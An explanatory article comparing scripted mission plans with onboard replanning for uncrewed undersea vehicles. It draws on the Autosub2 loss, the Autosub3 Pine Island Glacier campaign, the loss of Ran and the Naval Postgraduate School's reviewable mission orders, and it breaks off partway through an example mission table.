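# Scripted mission plans versus onboard replanning for uncrewed undersea vehicles

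## Mission scripts, onboard replanning and the loss of contact underwater

An uncrewed undersea vehicle is a submersible that operates with nobody aboard. A pilot on a ship steers some of these vehicles through a cable. Others, called autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), have no cable, and once one dives, its operators can seldom watch what it does, let alone correct it. Oceanographers use AUVs to measure the water and map the seabed, companies use them to inspect pipelines, and navies use them to scout and search for mines.

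A vehicle that is out of contact can follow a scripted mission or replan onboard. A scripted mission is a list of waypoints and tasks fixed before launch, usually with triggers that start a set action under preset conditions, such as a low battery or an expired time limit. In onboard replanning, software on the vehicle builds a new plan during the mission. It uses a model of what the vehicle can do and the resources each action uses, along with goals that specify results, such as a survey of one area, but not the steps to reach them. A team can read a script line by line before launch, but the script covers only what its writers thought of. Because a planner can respond to events that nobody foresaw, nobody can read all its plans beforehand.

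### Why contact fails

Seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that at about 10 kHz they travel only a few metres, according to Li, Chitre and Stojanovic (2025) in *Underwater acoustic communications*. Blue-green light travels further than other colours, but no more than about 100 metres. Longer links therefore rely on sound, which can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres but carries only a few kilobits per second over 10 km, and less as the distance grows. Hydro International's *Underwater communications and the level of autonomy of AUVs* puts the typical rate over tens of kilometres at a few hundred bits per second. At 300 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than seven hours to send, while a short message with position and battery level takes a second or two. A team on an acoustic link can therefore learn where the vehicle is and whether it is working properly,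 but very little about what its sensors have found.

Sound is also slow, at about 1,500 metres per second, so a question and its answer take 13 seconds over 10 km and more than two minutes over 100 km. Echoes off the surface and the seabed smear the signal, and a moving vehicle can pass in and out of zones where it hardly arrives. An acoustic link also needs a ship, buoy or robot boat at the other end. Phillips, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Autosub Long Range 1500* that without one, there is no viable way to pass data between a submerged vehicle and the shore.

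Vehicles therefore surface to communicate by satellite and correct their position by GPS. During its long trial in 2022, the Autosub Long Range 1500, a research vehicle of Britain's National Oceanography Centre, surfaced every 12 to 24 hours to report and collect instructions. Surfacing takes time, and Phillips and colleagues count the surface among the riskier places for a vehicle because waves can break its fins and passing ships can hit it. The satellite link has limited capacity, so operators receive a reduced version of the data. Surfacing can also give away a military vehicle's position, through its hull or its transmissions. Vehicles under an ice shelf, where Britain lost Autosub2 in 2005, cannot surface.

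Undersea vehicles can now run long missions. Marine Technology News' *Cellula Robotic Envoy AUV Surpasses 2,000km Submerged on Hydrogen Fuel Cell* (2026) reports that the vehicle travelled 2,023 km in 385 hours (16 days) under water, making more than 4,000 turns and manoeuvres. Kongsberg's *Smashing AUV records, HUGIN Endurance completes a multi-week fully autonomous mission* describes a run of 1,200 nautical miles (about 2,200 km) with no human interaction and no outside navigation aid after the first ten hours. Both accounts are manufacturers' claims. In the second, "fully autonomous" means that nobody intervened, so the vehicle could have followed a plan that never changed.

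The Autosub trial lasted five weeks, covered nearly 2,000 km and used half the battery. From this, Phillips and colleagues judge missions of three to four months realistic. In *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*, Fletcher (2026) gives a range of over 2,000 nautical miles for Dive-XL, the large vehicle that the US Navy chose in March 2026 for a programme requiring long periods under water without GPS. However, the Taiwanese journalist 吳, in *「鬼鯊」2.0 安杜里爾獲選美海軍超大型水下自主潛艇*, reports only a single demonstrated run of 100 hours, with a fully submerged trip of more than 1,000 nautical miles still a target.

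A submerged vehicle with no live operator must make its own control decisions, but people can still plan its mission. The Autosub vehicle crossed its 2,000 km on lists of manoeuvres that people on shore had written, one list at a time. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) overlooks this possibility when it argues that the vehicle must make its own planning decisions too, and so comes close to treating the loss of contact as settling the choice of design. Replanning vehicles have also operated at sea. In *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders*, Darvariu, Reed and colleagues (2026) ran gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, for about three months and 1,000 km in the North Sea, with a new route computed at each surfacing.

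### Where the plan sits

Control software on these vehicles is layered, with slow decisions above fast ones. *Autonomous AUV Mission Planning and Replanning*, a paper by Woodrow, Purry and colleagues from a British defence programme that was preparing sea trials for 2006, describes the usual arrangement. The top, deliberative layer decides what to do, in what order and with what resources. A sequencer below it reads the resulting script and issues each task in turn. Behaviours then turn each task into demands for heading, depth and speed, and control loops at the bottom move the fins and the propeller.

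The behaviour layer can make a vehicle swerve, slow down or take a wider path without changing its fixed plan. *Morpheus* (2022) describes a small, agile AUV running MOOS-IvP, a control program in which each behaviour is a separate module with one purpose. One behaviour may steer towards the next waypoint while another steers away from an obstacle, and a solver reconciles them.

For a conventional vehicle, people plan the mission on shore or on the ship, then load the finished script aboard. An onboard planner takes over part of that work. In the British design, the planner still gives the sequencer a script, but it can update that script after the vehicle dives.

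### From a fixed list to a planner

The simplest mission script lists the points the vehicle must visit, in order, before it surfaces. Triggers add predefined reactions to events. The most drastic reaction is to abort the mission, often by dropping a weight and floating up. *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024) gives a simple example of a trigger, in which a battery check either lets the inspection continue or sends the vehicle to the surface to hold its position.

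A mission list with branches can give the vehicle other work instead of just ending the mission, for example "if area B has taken more than five days, skip area C". Woodrow and colleagues called a script with simple branching the general practice at the time. Each branch is easy to read on its own, but ten independent yes-or-no branches make 1,024 possible routes through a mission. Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, address this problem with behaviour trees, which arrange checks and actions in a hierarchy of modules so that the structure stays simple enough to analyse for safety.

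In plan modification, software on the vehicle adds or removes parts of an approved plan and keeps the rest. For example, it may drop a goal when the probability that the energy will last falls too low. All of the vehicle's possible actions still come from material that people prepared.

With a full planner, people approve goals and limits, and the software writes the steps. In Woodrow and colleagues' interface, the user draws goals on a chart and gives each a value, a duration and time limits. The user can also set constraints that every plan must obey, such as a zone the vehicle may not enter. The software first makes a rough plan from approximate estimates of the resources each goal needs, choosing which goals fit the available energy and in what order. It then works out each task in detail and returns to the rough plan if the detailed estimates no longer fit. During the mission it compares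 energy use and progress with the plan, and replans if the gap is large enough. In a simulated test with five goals, it kept four and rejected the fifth, which had a lower priority and needed more energy than the vehicle had. Oceanographers in California ran T-REX, a system with an onboard planner, at sea on a vehicle named Dorado.

A vehicle can adapt without replanning. In the pipeline inspection used in *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026), a failed thruster or murky water makes the vehicle change how it searches, but its list of tasks stays the same. Only a critically low battery changes the plan, by interrupting the search and adding recharging as a new task.

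### Three ways to lose what people meant

For a vehicle out of contact, human intent is what the people who launched it wanted done or avoided, including in situations the written plan doesn't cover. A vehicle can go against that intent by following the plan after the plan's purpose no longer applies, by abandoning a purpose it could have met, or by doing something nobody approved. The Autosub trial produced clear cases of the first two within about a week.

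On 15 May 2022 the vehicle set off on a leg of about 90 km to the south. A compass calibration had failed, and a software bug had left bad values in place. The vehicle steered from waypoint to waypoint using its own position estimates, and about two days later it was on the surface close to where it had started. By its own measurements it had completed the script. The leg had become pointless within the first hours, but the script included no check for that. A plan can also become outdated when nothing has failed. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) notes that in long monitoring missions, poorly known regions may matter most at first and return visits to valuable spots may matter more later. A script written on launch day keeps its original priorities unless its author planned for the shift.

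A week after the compass failure, at the edge of the continental shelf, the altitude sensor began falsely reporting a seabed close below the vehicle in deep water. Phillips and colleagues later blamed the processing of echoes in water thick with the spring bloom. A safety stop brought the vehicle up, and repeated dives ended the same way. The trigger worked as written, even though the survey was still feasible. Operators saved the deployment over the satellite link by trying test dives, working out where the sensor could be trusted, and giving the vehicle a different route down the slope. A looser safety stop would have kept the survey going, but on another day it might have let the vehicle hit the bottom. Whoever writes a trigger always faces this trade-off and has to settle it before launch.

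Unapproved action is the standing worry about planners. The British transit planner chose a route by minimising a cost that can be written as

*C = aE + bT + cP + dD*

where *E* is energy, *T* time, *P* physical risk and *D* the risk of detection. The user sets the weights *a* to *d*. For one and the same trip, weights that favoured energy sent the vehicle across a shallow area, and more cautious weights took it around. Someone who had turned up the weight on energy would have approved that crossing without ever picturing it. A weight only makes shallow water expensive, so a large enough saving elsewhere can buy it, whereas a constraint rules it out at any price.

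Woodrow and colleagues briefly mention a second difficulty. The operator's computer runs its own copy of the planner, and its plan and the vehicle's diverge as the mission goes on. Between contacts, the operator sees an estimate of the vehicle's current plan, based on its last reported position, progress and battery level.

### Four areas, three weeks and a stronger current

Suppose a vehicle has three weeks to survey four areas, A to D in that order. The run out takes two days, each area takes four, and the run home takes three from any of them. If one unit of energy is a day of normal running, the plan needs 21 units and the battery holds 22. On day six the currents strengthen, and keeping to schedule raises the vehicle's energy use by 15% for the rest of the trip. Propeller power rises with the cube of speed through the water, so if the propeller draws half the total power, going 9% faster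 is enough to cause this increase.

After five days the battery holds 17 units. The remaining 16 days now need 18.4.

Without an energy trigger in its script, the vehicle completes all four areas but runs out of energy on day 20, a little over a day short of home. With the trigger "at four units, go home", it turns back a little over two days into area D, losing 1.7 of its four days there, and gets home with about half a unit to spare. If the trigger sets off an abort instead, the vehicle floats in area D until someone recovers it, which can take months. The glider Redwing surfaced damaged in the Atlantic in January 2026 and drifted for four months before a passing research yacht recovered it, according to RUCOOL's *Redwing recovery*.

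A planner also has to cut 1.7 survey days to get home with the same reserve, because replanning adds no energy and slowing down to save some would overrun the three weeks. But it can choose which days to cut. If D is the reason for the voyage, the planner can shorten or drop B and finish D.

But it will do that only if someone has given D a higher value. If all four values are equal, a planner that treats each area as all or nothing will tend to drop the one that takes the most energy to survey, which is D if D lies in the strongest current. The vehicle then returns with complete data from three areas and none from D, the one that mattered, whereas the plain script would have brought back more than half of D's data.

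Someone who has ranked the areas can get most of the benefit of a planner from a script, by putting D first or writing a branch that skips B when the battery is low. A planner becomes worthwhile when a problem occurs that no branch covers, or when two problems occur together, but it still needs the ranking. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a similar case with four waypoints and a vehicle behind schedule. Software reorders the tasks in the fully autonomous version, and an operator does so in the semi-autonomous one. An operator who is in contact with the vehicle can decide on day six that D matters most, without having written it down beforehand. If there is no contact, that judgement must already be stored on the vehicle, and a single number per area may not capture it, because half a temperature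 survey is probably worth about half as much as a full one, while half a search for mines in a channel may be worth nothing.

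## Autosub under Antarctic ice: fixed missions and fixed emergency actions

An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, often hundreds of metres thick, with a sea-filled cavity beneath it. A vehicle in that cavity cannot surface, so in an emergency it depends entirely on the actions its operators chose before launch. Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton sent Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005 and its successor, Autosub3, under another in 2009, both on scripted missions. Autosub2 did not return from its second mission under the ice. Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions, once with a damaged nose.

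### Mission 383

Autosub2 was nearly seven metres long, weighed 3.6 tonnes and could travel about 400 km on some 5,000 alkaline D cells. On 13 February 2005 it made its first trip under the Fimbul ice shelf. Following the script for mission 382, it travelled 25 km in at a fixed height above the seabed and returned higher up so that its sonar could map the ice overhead. It surfaced eleven hours after diving, with its position estimate off by about 400 metres.

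Mission 383 followed three days later, with the same reach on a more southerly track. The vehicle dived and circled a start waypoint while the team on the ship checked its depth, speed, battery voltage and leak sensor over an acoustic link. The angle of the stern fins looked a little high at first but had settled when the team checked again. Fifteen minutes after launch, they sent the command to start. The vehicle was then scripted to run into the cavity at 100 metres above the seabed, climb and dive repeatedly between seabed and ice as far as the turning point, and return close under the ice.

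Six hours into the mission, the ship returned to listen for the vehicle's emergency beacon. The beacon normally chirped every ten minutes but was now chirping every minute, which signalled an abort. Further listening showed that the vehicle was not moving. Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, put it beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 km from the seaward edge. The team knew where it was but had no way to reach it, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*.

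### An abort needs a surface

In open water, aborting a mission means losing the rest of it but gives a very good chance of saving the vehicle. Griffiths and Trembanis call open water relatively benign where it is away from the coast and shipping lanes and no deeper than the vehicle's hull can withstand. There, a vehicle in trouble can rise to the surface or settle on the seabed without being crushed, and report its position from either. Autosub2 carried a weight to drop in an emergency, but it hardly needed to drop it to float, because its engineers had ballasted it to be 8 to 12 kg buoyant and it rose whenever the propeller stopped.

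This arrangement had protected the vehicle from a mistake five days before the loss. On a test dive outside the ice shelf, the vehicle headed north as soon as it dived because somebody had compiled and loaded the wrong version of the mission script. A time limit kept it out of serious trouble, and it surfaced an hour later. The limit worked without any information about what had gone wrong because surfacing early in open water is nearly always harmless.

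Even there, the emergency action can fail. The National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose* describes an earlier trial of Autosub2 off south-west England that ended with the vehicle stuck on the bottom. A faulty altimeter had let it plough through soft sediment for some time, and the mud in its nose made it too heavy to rise after it dropped its abort weight.

The emergency rule "if in doubt, come up" depends on there being open water overhead. Under an ice shelf, a vehicle that follows it floats up, meets the ice and stays there until its battery runs down. Because the rule works in open water and the assumption isn't written in the script, a reviewer can read every line and find no error.

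### What the inquiry could establish

*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure aboard the vehicle, but the board never saw the wreck and could not identify which failure it was. It instead estimated the likelihood of different failures, and judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely to have caused the loss. The two are hard to tell apart from a ship, because either one leaves the buoyant vehicle pressed against the ice with its beacon switched to the one-minute signal. *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (Fazackerley, 2005), published before the inquiry's report, says the robot got into trouble and tried to float to the surface. That sounds like an abort, but the board did not settle on that explanation.

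It then asked where the underlying fault had most probably come from:

| Source of the fault | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

According to Griffiths and Trembanis, the inquiry produced these figures by having its experts meet and agree on a single judgement, a method open to group-think, so the 52% is much less certain than it looks. The ranking does fit the vehicle's history. Autosub2 had a major rebuild after its 2003 season because of weak commercial underwater connectors, and Strutt again singled out connectors and wiring harnesses, with their many possible leakage paths, as the place where more care would do most good. He also found that the team had sound engineering habits but no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk, which he called a major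 management weakness.

The table classifies faults by where they began and omits what the vehicle did once a fault appeared, which is what the abort rule governs. If a damp connector produced a false alarm and the vehicle aborted, the fault would belong under assembly, even though the vehicle might have come home had the script made it ignore the alarm or turn round.

### Whether a planner would have brought it back

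The inquiry assigned half of the probability to a power failure, which no software could have overcome because a planner runs on the same batteries as everything else. In the other half, the outcome depends on what caused the abort. Open water was 15 km away, nearly three hours at Autosub2's usual speed, so a vehicle with a serious leak might not have reached it whatever its software did. A vehicle with a false alarm or a minor fault probably would have. A better reaction therefore had at most an even chance of saving Autosub2, and the chance falls with the share of possible aborts caused by serious faults.

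That better reaction did not require a planner either, since one scripted line, "on a fault, go back the way you came", would have provided most of the benefit. A planner would have helped further if the way back was blocked, or if the vehicle had to weigh a weak battery against a longer but safer route. Its model would also have had to include the fact that floating up under ice is fatal. A planner whose model lists surfacing as an emergency action that is always available makes the same mistake as the script, and the mistake is harder to find in a model than in a list.

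Faulty sensors are no kinder to planners. The altimeter that sent Autosub2 into the mud would have given a planner the same wrong height.

### Putting a number on the next campaign

Southampton already had Autosub3 in service, and scientists had funding to take it under Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. After the inquiry, the group drew up a risk process. The vehicle's owner first chooses an acceptable probability of loss, based mainly on the vehicle's cost, its age and the owner's appetite for risk, and then compares it with the estimated probability of loss for the proposed campaign.

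Estimating the risk of loss was difficult because too few vehicles have been lost under ice shelves to compute a rate. Griffiths and Trembanis expected shelf ice to be the most dangerous of four environments and open water the least, with coastal water and sea ice in between. The outside evidence they could gather was thin and mixed. One marine insurer had paid no claims for lost AUVs in two years, and the manufacturer Hydroid, which had built about 150 vehicles, was believed to have lost none. But the Seaglider's developers had lost eight of their first ten vehicles and then only two of the next twelve, in waters from open ocean to sea ice. Based on those figures, the newness of a design affects the risk at least as much as ice does.

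Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, took a more formal route. They gave ten specialists a list of 63 faults that Autosub3 had shown on 28 missions and asked how probable it was that each fault would lead to loss in each of the four environments. This time the experts worked separately, and the researchers pooled their answers mathematically. From the pooled answers they built a survival function, *S(x)*, the chance that the vehicle is still in one piece after *x* kilometres. They applied it to four versions of the Antarctic campaign:

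| Version of the campaign | Chance of losing the vehicle | Monitored run before each mission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum set of missions, no sea ice | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, 30 km of sea ice in front of the glacier | 17% | 33 km |
| Desired set, no sea ice | 20% | 43 km |
| Desired set, 30 km of sea ice | 23% | 48 km |

The owner accepted all four. Even with precautions, the chance of losing a vehicle worth millions was one in five, which is very high.

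The last column is the main precaution. Before each mission the vehicle runs for a set distance in water where the team can still recover it, and goes under the ice only if nothing fails. The chance of losing it over the next *D* kilometres, after *d* monitored ones, is

*1 − S(d + D) / S(d)*

If faults were equally likely at every kilometre, *d* would cancel out and the monitored run would have no benefit. The run helps to the extent that faults show up early, as a fault in a badly assembled connector is likely to do on the first descent. The precaution therefore targets the inquiry's largest category.

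The estimate was based on faults that Autosub3 had already shown, so it could account only indirectly for unknown shapes in the ice, which turned out to pose the campaign's worst danger.

### Six missions under Pine Island Glacier

The campaign ran from the American icebreaker *Nathaniel B. Palmer* in January 2009 and is described by Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues (2012) in *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity*. Each run began with about five hours in open water, during which the team could watch the vehicle's progress and send an abort signal. Once the vehicle was more than 5 km under the ice, they lost all contact with it. The ship left to do other work and returned to the recovery point at the programmed end time. Between missions the team could load a new script by radio without taking the vehicle out of the water.

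Autosub3 travelled 510 km in 94 hours beneath the Pine Island Glacier, according to the Autosub chapter of the *NBP09-01 Cruise Report* (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2009). The chapter gives 887 km in 167 hours for the whole campaign, which matches the totals for the eight missions in its log, two of them test runs in open water. *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009) also reports almost four days under the ice. The National Oceanography Centre's web page, *Visit to the Pine Island Glacier*, gives 167 hours and 510 km, which combines the time for the full campaign with the distance under the ice.

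The scripts relied heavily on measured distances. On three shorter missions, the vehicle followed the seabed at a height of 200 metres to a turning point about 30 km in, then came out 100 metres below the ice, never rising above a depth of 500 metres. The three longer missions aimed for the place 60 km in where the glacier leaves the ground. The team could not say in advance where to turn, so they programmed the vehicle to turn when the gap between seabed and ice shrank to about 200 metres.

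Rules of this kind worked even when the seabed was very different from what the planners expected. Autosub3 discovered a ridge 300 metres high crossing the cavity, where they had assumed a fairly flat seabed because the known water depths at the two ends were similar. The script gave heights above the bottom, so the vehicle passed over the ridge without any replanning. A script that gave fixed depths for a flat bottom might have driven it into the ridge.

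The vehicle found its way back by dead reckoning, combining an inertial navigation system with sonar that measured its speed against the seabed or the ice. McPhail, who led the Autosub team, stressed in The Engineer's *Robo sub surveys glacier* that it had to return to a rendezvous fixed beforehand, without a pilot or a wire. The team had also fitted Autosub2 with a homing mode in case drifting ice covered the meeting point. Once the vehicle heard four correctly spaced chirps from the ship, it left its route and steered for the sound, from up to 15 km away. The homing mode worked off Greenland in 2004, but in a test near Fimbul in 2005 the vehicle lost the signal about 300 metres from the ship.

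Autosub2 also had a simple rule for avoiding collisions. If an object ahead kept closing and came within 100 metres, or if the vehicle had less than 50 metres of water to work in, it backed off for a kilometre and tried again on a track shifted sideways by a random amount of up to 500 metres. Off Greenland it needed three attempts to get round one iceberg keel. Nobody could have predicted that track before launch, so even a scripted vehicle can take a path that no person has reviewed, although people had reviewed the limit on how far this one could stray.

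### The crevasse, and what the scripts missed

The first three missions went as planned after the team dealt with some trouble in open water. On one dive, the downward sonar registered a layer of scattering material at about 500 metres as the seabed, and the vehicle retreated to a safe waypoint because the water appeared too shallow. The team responded in 2009 by reducing the sonar's maximum range to 440 metres. A similar fault, also a false seabed, kept Autosub Long Range from its survey in 2022.

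Mission 431, the first long mission, reached 55 km. The script then had Autosub3 follow the underside of the ice back at a fixed distance below it. The 500-metre ceiling gave no protection because the ice in the inner cavity was deeper than that. The vehicle followed the ice upwards into a crevasse in the glacier's base and struck the side wall. It had to dive more than 100 metres to find a way out, according to The Antarctic Sun's *Pine Island cruise* (2009), and then travelled the 55 km back to the ship.

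The vehicle got home because its emergency action was no longer to float up. The failed avoidance, logged as an emergency exception, ended the survey. The vehicle stopped collecting the measurements planned for the way out and headed for the recovery point under its own power. The collision had damaged its nose, some plumbing on an ocean sensor and the connector of the acoustic modem, none of which it needed to get back. McPhail and colleagues write that any significant technical failure that far under the ice would have meant total loss, so the new emergency action protected the vehicle against the terrain but did little against a failed battery or motor.

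An onboard planner probably would not have kept the vehicle out of the crevasse if its model had contained the same instruction to stay 100 metres below the ice and the same lack of information about the ice's shape. A minimum depth for the inner cavity would have. Within two days, the team made a similar change by rewriting the remaining missions to follow only the seabed in the inner cavity. They also turned the mapping sonar to face down.

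The engineers had written every rule in the scripts, but they caught one bad interaction between a trigger and a waypoint list and missed a similar one. Before the long missions, they realised that if the vehicle met low headroom early and turned back, its next waypoint might lie deeper in the cavity. The vehicle would then turn inwards again, find the way blocked and abort. They removed the zig-zag of waypoints that created this risk. But on mission 433 the vehicle met low headroom earlier than expected, turned, found an ice keel between itself and its next waypoint, and aborted.

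That abort prevented the vehicle from collecting planned data. The script had called for climbs and dives over the last 30 km to sample the water between seabed and ice, but the vehicle, undamaged this time, went straight to the safe waypoint. Software able to resume part of a plan, or a branch in the script, could have started the sampling once the vehicle was back in the outer cavity, where a route was already known from three missions. Instead, the team on the ship replanned by hand in the day or so between dives. Mission 434 took a route into the inner cavity that they knew to be safe, explored to the south and north, and sampled the water on the way out.

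Autosub's return from all six missions does not prove that the precautions worked, because a campaign with a one-in-five chance of losing the vehicle would still end well four times out of five. The crevasse incident is better evidence, because something did go wrong and the vehicle's fixed reaction brought it back.

### Ran, and other vehicles under the ice

Autosub3 returned to Pine Island Glacier in 2014, following tracks its operators had again set from radar measurements of the ice. In 2018, Autosub Long Range spent 51 hours under Antarctic ice and covered 108 km, according to Ocean News' *NOC’s ALR Boaty McBoatface Completes First Under-Ice Antarctic Mission*. Australia's nupiri muka followed still simpler instructions beneath the edge of the Sørsdal Glacier, holding either a set height above the uncharted seabed or a set depth under the ice, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's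 *Submarine ventures under ice in an Australian first*.

The heaviest user was Ran, a seven-metre AUV belonging to the University of Gothenburg. The university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that Ran ran programmed missions under the Dotson ice shelf for 27 days in 2022, covering more than 1,000 km. It disappeared on the return visit in 2024. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme using Ran, says it failed to surface at the meeting point on the last planned mission of the cruise, and searches with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones found nothing.

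Ran appears to have vanished on the last weekend of January. The collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but that cannot be right, because the university's release, reprinted as *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024), is dated 31 January, and the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* says that Ran vanished "this weekend". The reprint's headline is misleading, since "Doomsday Glacier" is a nickname for Thwaites and the vehicle was under Dotson.

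Ran's loss is little help in choosing between scripts and planners. Autosub2 left a beacon, a position and enough evidence for an inquiry to narrow the possible causes to two. No one found a signal from Ran, so a collision, a flooded connector, a navigation error and a badly chosen emergency action all remain possible.

Ran's owner is going back under the ice. Ran was insured, unlike Autosub2, whose team had thought a new vehicle would be cheaper than the premium. The project's leader, Anna Wåhlin, still had to look for money to cover the insurer's deductions and five years of price rises. A large donation has since paid for a successor, Ran II, which is due for delivery in the winter of 2026/2027, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

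## The Naval Postgraduate School's reviewable mission orders

Autosub3's engineers caught one bad interaction between a trigger and a waypoint list before launch but missed another much like it. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, which began research on undersea vehicles in the early 1990s, later turned to missions that an officer can review case by case before launch. Don Brutzman, a retired submarine officer, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee make what is probably the strongest naval argument for fixed plans. In their view, a commander answers for whatever a vehicle does, but nobody can fairly answer for conduct that he or she could not foresee. The way to foresee what a vehicle will do out of contact is to give it orders that are short enough to read and that it follows exactly.

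Their argument is about armed vehicles, but they also apply it to survey vehicles, because an unarmed vehicle can still kill people by colliding with a ship.

### From reasoning to reading

The group first put a reasoning program aboard the vehicle. Phoenix, about six feet (1.8 metres) long, went to sea in the mid-1990s with a separate computer running Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the machine searches for a proof. People gave Phoenix a list of mission phases, and the top layer of its software queried Prolog to find out whether the rules and facts allowed some way to carry out the list. Phoenix carried out the mission as a by-product of the search for that proof, and aborted the mission if the search failed.

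All of Phoenix's missions in the water succeeded, but the group still gave up the approach. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that the group learned from Phoenix that nobody can, in general, prove such a reasoning program correct for a given mission. The group also found that a finite list of states, with fixed rules for moving between them, was enough for every mission it expected to run. Aries, the larger vehicle that replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s, ran missions defined this way in Monterey Bay, and the group checked them by going through every possible outcome.

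No procedure can settle every question in the kind of logic that the group had in mind, but a particular small set of rules may still be easy to check. The practical complaint is stronger. Two rules that contradict each other can produce conduct that nobody expected, and a person who adds a rule has to work out what it changes everywhere else, whereas a changed line in a list of states affects the step it describes. The complaint also applies to onboard planners, which derive their plans from general principles and can produce far more of them than anyone could read.

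### A submarine's chain of command

The Rational Behavior Model, the software structure the group introduced in 1993, remained in use after Phoenix. It copies the chain of command of a crewed submarine. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) matches each of the model's three layers to members of the crew. The execution level, at the bottom, does the work of the enlisted crew who operate the diving planes, rudder and engine. The tactical level does the work of the watch officers, which includes holding course and depth, avoiding obstacles, carrying out search patterns, and tracking the vehicle's position and surroundings. The strategic level, at the top, fills the commanding officer's role and selects the next task.

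The strategic level has no clock, map or battery reading. It sends down one order and waits for a one-word reply. The current task and that reply determine the next order. This job is much narrower than a real captain's, and the group wants it narrow so that a person can read all of its logic. In the British design, Woodrow and colleagues put a planner at this level.

The tactical level therefore has to handle time and energy limits, which makes some ordinary branches awkward to write. For example, the strategic level cannot count days, so to express the rule "if area B has taken more than five days, skip area C", an operator would have to give the search of B a five-day limit and skip C if the result is "out of time". But this also ends the search of B after five days, which the original rule did not do.

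Operators write the orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, or AVCL. Its lower-level commands are helm orders that any ship's officer would recognise, such as a course to steer or a depth to hold. Its higher-level commands cover twelve kinds of task, including searching, patrolling, making a rendezvous, sampling the environment, marking a target, jamming and attacking. AVCL is structured text that both people and programs can read, so a program can check for a misspelled task or an impossible depth before launch.

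A search order in AVCL gives the area, a band of depths and a required probability of detection. One example covers a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres with a required probability of 0.8. The order does not specify how to search, so the tactical level works out the route and the pattern. In simulation, it planned a path that avoided forbidden zones on the way. This design therefore also plans aboard the vehicle, but only within one task at a time.

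### Three ways to finish a task

The group turned the strategic level into mathematics with what it calls a mission execution automaton. The starting point is the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which consists of a finite table of states and a tape that holds symbols. The group replaced the tape with an outside agent, either a robot or a person, that receives orders and returns one of a few agreed replies. The core of the automaton is a function

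*δ(q, r) = q′*

where *q* is the current task, *r* the reply and *q′* the next task. Another function, *γ(q)*, gives the order that goes to the vehicle during task *q*. A general program, the mission execution engine, can run any table of this kind. The Prolog version took 14 lines, and a five-task mission took another 28.

In 2013 a task could end only in success or failure, and a task that ran into a constraint counted as failed. Brutzman and colleagues suggested a third exit in their 2013 paper, and the group then adopted it. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) calls the three exits success, failure and constraint. By 2020 the third was called "exception". The third exit is useful because a search that finds nothing and a search that the vehicle breaks off because ships are overhead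 call for different next steps. It also requires more of the vehicle, which should leave the task when it is about to break a constraint and so has to predict the breach.

The group has been less consistent about what else belongs under the third exit. In 2017 Brutzman and colleagues also used it for a task that runs out of time and for one whose success or failure the vehicle cannot determine. In other work from the same period, a task that runs out of time counts as a failure. The convention affects which task the vehicle does next, so an operator has to know which one the software follows.

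### What an operator has to vouch for

For an operator to take responsibility for a mission, the group sets three requirements:

- **Semantic correctness.** The operator fully understands the mission, and can be sure that it will move from one task to the next as intended in all foreseeable circumstances.
- **Consistent clarity.** The vehicle runs the same text that the operator approved, and nothing between approval and execution can change its meaning.
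- **Executable composition.** Every task in the mission is one that people trust this vehicle to do. They must also trust it to notice when it cannot finish a task or is about to break a constraint.

The requirement about the text is hard to reconcile with how the group uses AVCL. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues counted it as an advantage that software can easily translate AVCL missions into many vehicles' command dialects, and the 2020 project automatically converted missions into Prolog and Lisp. Even if a translation preserves the meaning perfectly, the operator also has to trust the translator.

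Brutzman and colleagues propose in the 2020 report that commanders compress, sign and then encrypt their orders. A digital signature would let the vehicle confirm who approved a mission and that nobody had altered it since. Unless the order also named its intended dive, a signature would not necessarily have stopped Autosub2's test dive on the wrong script, because the wrong version of an order can also carry a valid signature.

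### Search, sample, rendezvous

The group's standard example is a mission of five tasks. The vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets a second vehicle in area C and goes to a recovery position. Its test logs show where the constraint exits of the first search, the rendezvous and the return lead. For the other two tasks, suppose that the operator sends the vehicle on to the rendezvous. The whole mission then fits in a small table:

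| Task | After success | After failure | After a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Search area B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Rendezvous in area C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
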